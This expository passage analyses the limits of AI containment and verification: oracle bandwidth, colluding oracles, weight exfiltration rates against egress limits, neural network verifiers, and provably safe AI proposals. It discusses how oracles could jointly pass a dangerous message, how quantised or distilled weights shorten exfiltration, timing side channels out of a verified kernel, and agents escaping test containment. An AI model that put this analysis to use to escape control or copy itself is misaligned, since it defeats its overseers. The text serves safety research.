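Ten bits can still be useful. If a drug company has 1,024 promising compounds and only one of them works, a 10-bit answer could save it more than a thousand trials. But the company has to come up with the compounds first. If it takes 500 bits to describe a new molecule, the chemists have to supply the 490 bits that a 10-bit answer leaves out. A low-bandwidth oracle is therefore good at choosing among options that people can already list, but it can do little to invent new ones.

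People also need a way to tell whether an oracle's choices are good. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an oracle that recommends which research project to fund. They suggest funding both its choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

### When answers add up

If an oracle gives n answers of k bits each, there are 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences of answers. Ten 10-bit answers allow about 10³⁰ sequences, too many for anyone to check. Checking the possible values of each answer separately takes only 85 hours, at 30 seconds per value. An oracle that answers one yes-or-no question every minute outputs 1,440 bits a day, enough for 180 characters of ordinary text.

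Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but the question has 1,024 possible answers. The designers might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. Each oracle is limited to 32 safe messages, but the pair can produce any of 1,024 combinations, which nobody has shown to be safe. Two oracles with the goal of escaping could each supply half of a dangerous message.

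The remedy is to check the first answer against reality, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second one anything. This works only for questions that people can split into parts they can verify separately. It also assumes that each oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer, which a limit on bits can't enforce. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests resetting the system after each run, which prevents some long-term plans because the oracle can't remember them. But copies of the same program may make the same plan independently.

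According to the same paper, limiting what goes into the box would probably help less, because a superintelligent oracle could deduce a great deal from any question, and people cannot calculate how much a question reveals.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, has no limit on the length of its answers. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone and later rewards the oracle for how accurately it predicted what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing by manipulating them.

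In one experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Its error fell to zero when its predictions stayed hidden but not when they were public, because publication changed the profits. For example, the network publicly predicted that one company would earn 6. That would have been correct if the prediction had stayed hidden, but after publication the company earned 7.8.

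A low-bandwidth oracle can only send answers from a list, whatever its motives. A counterfactual oracle has no such hard bound. It can send anything, and it is safe only if training has given it the intended motive and it can't tamper with the reward.

### The information that control requires

Information theory also limits what a controller can do with its measurements. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare *open-loop* control, which acts without looking at the system, with *closed-loop* control, which uses feedback. They measure success by how much the controller reduces the system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about its state. Their theorem is

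ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy with measurement, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without it. I(X;C) is the information the controller C has about the system's state X. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the pair's longer paper, states that each bit of this information increases the reduction by at most one bit.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it without looking still leaves it equally likely to be on or off. A controller that looks first gains one bit of information and can ensure the switch ends up off, which reduces the switch's entropy by one bit.

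The theorem sets a minimum rate of measurement for chaotic systems. In the pinball example, errors grow fivefold with each bounce, so a magnet that keeps the ball on course needs at least log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of information about the ball per bounce. If the camera supplies less than that, no controller can hold the ball on its path indefinitely, however intelligent it is.

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single closed-loop action. A controller that measures and acts repeatedly can gain new information each time, so limiting the information from one measurement doesn't limit what the controller achieves over a year.

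The more serious difficulty is that harm often requires no such information. Suppose a power grid has 1,000 circuit breakers, each independently open or closed with equal probability, so the entropy is 1,000 bits. A controller that can only flip breakers must gain 1,000 bits of information to be sure of opening them all. But a controller that can send the command "open" can send it to every breaker without measuring any of them, which blacks out the grid and reduces the entropy by 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this because ΔH_open is then 1,000 bits. Touchette and Lloyd note that measurement is unnecessary when the controller has actions that lead to the same state from any starting point.

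Other kinds of harm increase entropy. An explosion leaves a building in a far less predictable state, and the theorem sets no minimum on the information needed to cause one. The theorem binds when an attacker has to keep an unstable system in a narrow range, as in flying a damaged aircraft to a particular target.

Cutting off an AI's sensors also doesn't reduce I(X;C) to zero, because the term includes all the information the controller has about the current state of the system being controlled, whatever its source. A model trained on a large share of the internet may already contain information about which equipment a power company uses and who runs it.

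### Copying a model's weights

For one kind of harm, people know roughly how much information it takes. Someone who steals an AI model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer could run beyond the developer's control. The weights of a large model take up a lot of space. With 500 billion weights of 16 bits each, they come to one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. If no more than a million bits can leave each second, copying them takes at least

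8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 93 days

The thief's skill does not change this figure. The delay gives the developer time to notice the theft. If security staff have a 5% chance of detecting it each day, the thief has less than a 1% chance of going undetected for 93 days.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the secure environments where it keeps model weights. Unusually heavy outgoing traffic may indicate a theft, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that copying the weights before being detected would be very difficult, even for a thief who had broken into much of its network. The announcement gives no rate, so readers can't calculate how many days a theft would take. The controls are among more than 100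 security measures, aimed mainly at attackers other than governments. In a later statement on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it had been working to improve this set of safeguards since then, but again gave no figure for outgoing data.

The 93-day estimate assumes that the thief needs the whole terabyte. Rounding each weight to 4 bits often reduces a model's ability only slightly, and it cuts the time to 23 days, which raises the chance of escaping detection to about 31%. A distilled model with 20 billion 4-bit weights would take 22 hours to send and would be less capable than the original, but perhaps capable enough for the thief's purpose. A thief with plenty of computers may want only the developer's training methods, which would take eight seconds to send if a description of them fits into one megabyte.

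The other premise is that the developer has counted every channel, including the legitimate ones. Suppose an AI company sends each customer 100 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, a limit of one megabit per second would serve only about 600 customers at a time. A company with 100,000 simultaneous customers needs about 170 times that rate, which is enough to send out a terabyte in 13 hours. Customers would notice if they received encoded weights instead of answers, and someone would have to collect the pieces from all of them. Hiding a little data in each normal answer would be far slower, but the company would then have to estimate how much data an answer can hide, which is much less certain than the speed of a cable.

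In the summer of 2026, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* from OpenAI and a 30 July disclosure from Anthropic each reported that AI agents had reached other organisations' systems during tests that should have contained them. These incidents do not contradict Shannon's theorem, because the agents were not isolated as the bound assumes.

A developer can make that premise easier to check by enforcing the limit in hardware. If the only connection to the computers holding the weights is a cable that can't carry more than a megabit per second, software inside can't raise the limit, even if an attacker controls all of it. Inspectors would still have to make sure that there is no second cable or wireless link and that nobody can walk out with a disk.

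## Proving properties of a neural network

A cap on outgoing data holds whatever the software behind it computes. *Neural network verification* limits the computation itself. Somebody chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

for every input x in X, the output f(x) is in Y

Here f is the network with its weights fixed. X might contain every image that can be made by changing the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a stop sign by at most 1%, and Y might contain every output that gives "stop sign" the highest score. A proof covers all the images in X, which are far too many to test.

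### A network with two neurons

The nonlinear step in many networks is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Consider

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

and suppose we need a proof that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method is *interval propagation*, which calculates a range for each step from the ranges before it. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x, which means they can't both be 1.

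Splitting on the sign of x recovers this. If x is positive, the second term is zero and y = x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and y = −x. Either way, y lies between 0 and 1, which proves the property.

Each split doubles the number of cases. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, which is 1,024 for 10 ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Many of these combinations never occur, but the verifier has to compute which ones.

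*Linear relaxation* avoids many of the splits by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, so we get the exact maximum without splitting. But the method isn't always exact. At x = 0, the line allows ReLU(x) to be as high as 0.5 when it is really 0, and in a deep network such gaps add up from layer to layer.

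### From aircraft to branch and bound

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 in all others. To exclude fractions, the network also computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which is zero only if the variable is exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes all these quantities zero exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every such formula quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

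Like other hardness results, this one is about the worst case. Katz and colleagues also verified real networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. One property they checked is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict".

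Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent and fixes the inconsistencies as it goes. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that the algorithm often needs no case splits. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), delaying the splits helped Reluplex verify networks ten times larger than earlier tools could.

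The original aircraft proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 of these problems with a time limit of about two minutes per problem. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47, the tools found an input that violated it.

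The best tools now combine linear relaxation with *branch and bound*. The verifier first computes linear bounds for the whole input set. If these are too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem in two, either by whether one ReLU is active or by the range of one input, and computes tighter bounds for each part. It drops every part it has proved safe and splits the rest again. Concorde, the traveling salesman solver, discards groups of tours in the same way.

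### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, which had 3,618 problems. The tool α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before. The table gives its 2025 results on five sets of problems. The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights.

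| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Problems settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

Most of the properties concern stability under small changes to the input. For the vision transformers, each pixel value may change by at most 1/255 of its full range, which nobody would notice. In another set of problems, the question is whether the network still recognises an object after a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

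Networks that are provably stable also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One was right on 83.5% of images from a standard test set, and the verifier proved that it stays right on 66.0% under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design was right on only 57.2% and provably stable on 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing.

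### Why network size is a poor guide

DeepSeek-R1, an open language model from 2025, has 671 billion weights, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about nine million times as many as the larger vision transformer. But the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify.

Only the ReLUs whose sign can change within the input set create extra cases. If the set allows one pixel of a photograph to change slightly, most ReLUs in VGG-16 may stay on one side of zero, so the verifier can treat them as linear. The image generators are also large, but only five of their inputs vary. A frontier model might therefore be easier to verify on a small input set than its size suggests. Difficulty also depends on how a network is written. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more ReLUs that can change sign, which makes the proof harder.

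In other ways the comparison overstates what verifiers can do. The team that proposed the vision transformers gave them only two or three layers because larger ones were too hard to verify. Another team simplified networks for database software to suit the competition. A proof about one forward pass of a language model also covers only the next token, not a whole answer.

Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. Replacing one word with "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Someone could define the input set as all versions of a prompt that swap certain words for synonyms, but if 100 words have two synonyms each, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, versions.

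### Transformers and language models

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". The main difficulty is attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. It multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and simple bounds on products are loose. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, interval propagation puts x times x between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative.

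Attention then turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values, one per token. Suppose we know each value exactly but each score only to within a range. The average is largest when every token whose value is above that average has the highest score in its range and every other token has the lowest. For n tokens, a verifier therefore only has to compare about n combinations of scores instead of 2ⁿ.

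*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) uses this kind of calculation and proves that no valid bound can be tighter when only the scores' ranges are known. Any further improvement requires tracking how the scores depend on one another. Interval propagation failed to track this kind of dependence between ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The paper tests its method on networks that classify small images. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports tighter interval bounds, with a larger advantage in deeper networks.

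*BEAVER* (2025) applies branch and bound to a language model's responses, without putting bounds on its internal arithmetic. Given one prompt and a rule that a program can check, it bounds the probability that the response obeys the rule. At each step it extends the most probable unfinished response by one token, using one forward pass. Suppose finished responses that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.70, those that break it 0.05, and unfinished ones 0.25. The probability of obeying the rule is then between 0.70 and 0.95, and the range narrows as the search continues.

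These are real bounds on a language model, but the method suits short answers. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, any particular 500-token response has a probability of at most 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. No feasible search could generate enough complete responses to narrow the range. The bounds also apply to only one prompt, and a user can type a different one.

### Errors in the verifier

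A verifier is a program and may have bugs. One set of problems in the 2025 competition contained 50 false properties, each with a violating input that was hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose team had designed the set, found violating inputs for all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the properties as true, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18.

Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold when the network runs on a real machine if the output comes very close to the edge of the permitted set. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another.

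Over two months, Claude Code, an AI programming system, wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026. As AI systems write more of the verifiers, checking the verifiers' results independently becomes more important. Kaulen and colleagues want tools to eventually output a complete proof whenever they declare a property true. A much simpler program could then check the proof, so a bug in the verifier could no longer produce a false guarantee by itself.

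### Guarantees from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* scales to much larger networks because it needs only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and outputs the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far the input can change without changing that answer.

Let the noise in each pixel value have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let p be the probability of the most common answer, where p is above one half. If somebody shifts the input by a distance d, the noisy copies of the old and new inputs still overlap heavily, so p can't fall very far. In the worst case it falls to

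Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, the answer can't change within a distance of 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If all 150,528 values in an image change equally, a distance of 0.58 allows each to change by only 0.0015, less than half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. In the 2019 experiments, a network was correct and provably stable within a distance of 0.5 on 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a second network to remove the noise before classification.

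The guarantee covers every change within the distance, including one chosen by an attacker. But nobody knows p exactly, so the system has to estimate it from samples, and the estimate has a small chance of being too high. In the 2019 experiments, each estimate used 100,000 runs per image, with an allowed error chance of 0.1%. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, not to the network without the added noise.

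Some newer probabilistic methods give weaker guarantees. The verifier NNV, for example, uses *conformal prediction* for larger networks. It runs the network on random inputs from the set and calculates a range that should contain the output for nearly all inputs drawn in the same way. An attacker can still search for the rare inputs whose outputs fall outside that range.

NNV probably used this method on the CIFAR-100 classifiers in 2025, where it reported 190 of 200 properties as true. α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 and found violating inputs for 29 others. Their verdicts therefore conflict on at least 19 properties, and the organisers marked 19 of NNV's verdicts as wrong after allowing for tiny rounding errors.

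### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Ordinary verifiers don't use information about how a network arrives at its answers. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of what the parts of a trained network compute, and its findings might make proofs shorter. Jason Gross and colleagues tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained one-layer transformers to find the largest number in a short list and then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

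Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running the model on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. With 20 numbers, this would take about 10³⁶ runs. A shorter proof can use an explanation, for example that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. There are only 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers, so a program can quickly check how much more the model attends to the larger number in each pair, and then check the copying separately.

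Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, because these proofs replace parts of the calculation with worst-case estimates. A more accurate explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of similar length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade explanations, since a wrong or vague explanation produces a long proof or a loose bound.

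The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Suppose the explanation gives the right answer a lead of 10 points but leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could raise or lower the lead by up to 0.2 points. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 2 points, and the right answer still wins easily. But a proof has to allow for all 100 lowering the lead, by as much as 20 points in total, so it can't guarantee the answer.

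In follow-up work, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks trained on operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. These networks are still far simpler than a language model. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. That might work for larger models, but the result would no longer be a hard bound.

### Stable outputs and harmless ones

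Verification puts hard bounds on what real networks do without assuming that they behave well, because the verifier starts from whatever weights training produced. If the network has a fault, the proof fails, as it did for 47 of the aircraft problems. The main assumptions are that the weights stay fixed, the verifier is correct and rounding doesn't matter, and engineers can check each one.

These bounds could bind on a system that an attacker is trying to fool with slightly altered images. They are much less useful against harm in general, because the properties are so narrow. A set of competition problems called safeNLP shows how little of a harm a provable property can cover. Its designers were worried about chatbots that give dangerous medical advice or hide that they are machines. They generated rephrasings of users' sentences and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list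 of numbers. The property to be proved is only that a small network assigns the same label to every point in the smallest box around the versions of a sentence.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems in 2025, and the property held in 433. Even then, the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rephrasing could land outside the box. A sentence inside the box gets the right label, but the proof says nothing about whether the chatbot's reply will hurt anyone.

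A larger verifier wouldn't solve this, because "causes no harm" isn't a set of outputs. Suppose a medical system recommends penicillin to two patients whose records, its only input, are identical. The drug cures one and kills the other, who has an unrecorded allergy. If Y includes the recommendation, a network proven to stay within Y can still cause the death. Excluding the recommendation from Y would prevent the death, but the first patient would also go without the cure. Making Y depend on the input doesn't help, because the two inputs are the same.

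A developer could restrict Y to outputs that are harmless in every possible situation, but few useful outputs would qualify. The alternative is to include the surroundings in the proof. Some competition problems already do this for simple controllers by combining the network with equations for how the machine moves. The verifier then checks that the machine stays within its limits from every safe starting state, where each state is described by two to six numbers. This guarantee covers the machine's motion, not just the network's output, but it also depends on the equations being right.

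## Proving that an AI system is safe in the world

To rule out harm in the world, a proof must cover what happens after an AI system's output leaves the computer. Some researchers want to require such proofs before letting powerful AI systems act at all.

### Two proposals

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes machines that will not act without a proof of safety. The proposal builds on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. With this method, a program comes with a proof that it meets a stated requirement, and the computer checks the proof before running the program.

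Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical devices. In one scenario they discuss, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the chips in the data centre would not run the AI program. The DNA machine would not make the sequence without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly without one.

AI may write the code and the proof, but people control the requirement, and AI never writes the program that checks the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the deployed systems to be ordinary software, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods during training, and AI tools would then rewrite those methods as code.

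Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*. Each has three parts besides the AI itself:

- a *world model*, which is a formal description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *specification*, which states precisely which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct

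The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible. The verifier can also check each action the network proposes, so nobody has to prove anything about the network's weights.

### One action, from plan to checker

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model has three premises: the reservoir now holds 9 million cubic metres of water, the river brings in at most 50 cubic metres per second, and the volume changes by the inflow minus the release. The specification requires the volume to stay below 10 million cubic metres for the next 24 hours, because the dam overflows above that. It also requires the release to stay at or below 60 cubic metres per second, because more would flood a town downstream.

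The AI proposes to release 40 cubic metres per second all day, and submits a proof with the plan. The release is below 60. In the worst case the river brings in 50 cubic metres per second for all 86,400 seconds of the day, so

volume ≤ 9,000,000 + (50 − 40) × 86,400 = 9,864,000 cubic metres

This is below 10 million. The checker opens the gates only if every line of the proof follows from the premises and earlier lines.

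If the AI had proposed to release only 30 cubic metres per second, the worst case would be 10,728,000 cubic metres, and no valid proof would exist. An AI that wanted to flood the valley might persuade an operator to accept that plan, but the checker would reject it.

The proof covers every pattern of inflow up to 50 cubic metres per second, so it doesn't depend on a weather forecast. But if a storm raises the inflow to 70, the dam overflows after about nine hours, even though the proof is correct. The dam can also overflow if a gauge is faulty. If the reservoir really holds 9.2 million cubic metres, the worst case rises to 10,064,000.

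In an example about self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that monitors check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and hand control to a backup system if they don't. At the dam, an inflow above 50 could trigger a release of 60. If the backup acted at once, the reservoir would stay below its limit for the day even with an inflow of 70. If the inflow exceeded about 71, the backup could fail too.

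### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

A formal proof is a list of statements. Each is either a premise or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules, so a program can check them one at a time. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, that has only 300 lines of code. The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

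Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, and very few of them prove anything useful. AI can help by guessing which steps are promising, and a wrong guess wastes only time because the checker rejects it.

A hostile AI would look for bugs in the proof checker, which is a good reason to keep it small. People can study 300 lines of code very closely. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, they then don't need to understand the AI's proof, which might be too long for anyone to read.

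The undecidability of program behaviour is not an obstacle either, because the checker can reject any plan that comes without a proof, including some harmless ones. But the default action after a rejection must also be proved safe. If the dam's gates stayed shut after a rejection, an inflow of 50 cubic metres per second would overflow it in under six hours.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find.

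The conclusion holds for a computer if the axioms describe every part of it correctly, although the proof might be too long for anyone to find. The conclusion doesn't carry over to the world, where the axioms are incomplete. The plan to release 30 cubic metres per second is safe on a dry day, but it has no proof because the world model allows an inflow of 50. The plan to release 40 has a proof, but the dam can still overflow in a storm that the model leaves out.

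### A verified kernel

The best-known precedent for these proposals is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers reported a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code always follow a formal specification. The proof covers every program that might run on the kernel, including malicious ones, and implies that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. According to the seL4 project, the proof also rules out common kinds of programming error, such as writing data past the end of the memory reserved for it.

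Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into methods and tools that later projects could reuse. Other work on the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

The developers also state what they did not prove. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works correctly, and that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The original proof also relied on the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, but automatic tools have since removed that assumption on some processors.

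The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The seL4 project says this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing channels, for example. If the other assumptions hold, an AI system boxed on seL4 couldn't escape through a bug in the verified code, but it might still send messages by varying how long its work takes, as Lampson described in 1973.

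Attackers can also make the hardware assumption fail. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that the contents of neighbouring cells change. The program performs only permitted operations, but the memory stops behaving as the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

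Still, the proof is very useful in practice. Ammann (2026) reports in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained test attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Attackers who can't use ordinary software bugs have to look for rarer weaknesses. The seL4 project also keeps its assumptions in a short list, so reviewers can concentrate on those instead of searching thousands of lines of code.

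### From the model to the world

The seL4 specification describes what happens inside a computer, which people designed to follow exact rules. Critics of the wider proposals object that no complete set of such rules exists for biology or society. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest known cells, which has about 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus can take years to do its harm.

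A prediction also needs data about the starting state. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation.

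A proof can leave out much of what determines whether a system is safe. For the Mars landing of NASA's Perseverance rover, engineers used formal verification to check that bugs would not make the landing software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software and programming. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

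Another problem is knowing whether a proof describes the machine in use. The buyer of a DNA synthesis machine may receive a valid proof about its design, but the machine itself could contain a faulty or altered part. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the verified program is the one answering. Critics conclude that such proofs would require thorough and continuing physical inspections. Ammann lists as an open problem how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question.

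Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three answers. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Even small errors in the model weaken this guarantee over time. With one step per minute and an ε of one in 10,000, the guarantee is 87% for a day but only about 1% for 30 days. The true chance of staying safe may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that. A 99% guarantee for a year would need an ε of about one in 50 million. Showing by observation, with 95% confidence, that ε is that small would take about 300 years of watching the model without seeing an error. Butler and Finelli found the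 same obstacle when they calculated how long it takes to test aircraft software.

The second answer is that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This inference is weak because an attacker needs to find only one way to cause harm and can correct the plan along the way, while a proof of safety has to rule out every way an action might cause harm, including ways nobody has thought of.

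Their third answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and probably the best argument for writing one, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them more likely to be correct. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the model should include all future effects that matter to the specification. To know that it does, people must already know that the action has no harmful effect outside the model, which is most of what they wanted to prove.

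People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, which avoids predicting what anyone will do. However, if a model of traffic allows other drivers to do anything, nobody can prove that a self-driving car will avoid a crash, and if it allows only sensible driving, the proof doesn't cover a drunk driver.

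### Choosing something easier to prove

Omohundro has since replied to the critics that engineers can design systems with a proof in mind, as the developers of seL4 did, so they don't need to verify whatever already exists. He says they can concentrate on the computers and infrastructure that an AI might attack.

He also points out that a proof doesn't require a simulation. The total energy E of a weight on a frictionless spring never changes, and the part stored in the spring is ½kx², where k is the stiffness and x the distance from rest. So x can never exceed √(2E/k). If E is 2 joules and k is 100 newtons per metre, we know the weight will always stay within 20 centimetres of its resting position, without calculating where it will be at any moment. The proof about the dam is similar. Engineers can often build machines that stay within such simple limits, but nobody has found a comparable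 limit for the behaviour of a society.

Omohundro concedes that people can't yet tell whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is safe. He suggests the much simpler requirement that the machine make only sequences a responsible authority has approved with a digital signature. If someone tampers with the machine, it erases the keys it needs to operate. The proof would then be about cryptography and electronics, and biologists would judge the sequences.

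This safeguard is sensible, and it could constrain someone who wants to make smallpox. But if the authority approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and the proof will still hold. The claim is narrower than the one in the 2023 paper, where AI would make only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues had already used the more modest wording in 2024, giving the example of machines that provably can't synthesise certain pathogens.

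Bridges show a similar difficulty. Omohundro argues that engineers already build reliable bridges by following design rules, and that a proof could show that a bridge designed by an AI follows them too. But the rules work partly because the people using them want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted it to fall could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agrees that current engineering rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants engineers to extend the proof to everything an adversary might do, which requires them to specify what the adversary can do.

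It is harder still to prove that a program will never harm systems that belong to other people. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests over the internet, and an old database server has an unknown bug that a certain sequence of those requests triggers. To prove that the program will never cause such damage, its developers would need an exact description of every system it might reach. They could instead prove that the program sends nothing to anyone, but a program boxed in this way is of little use.

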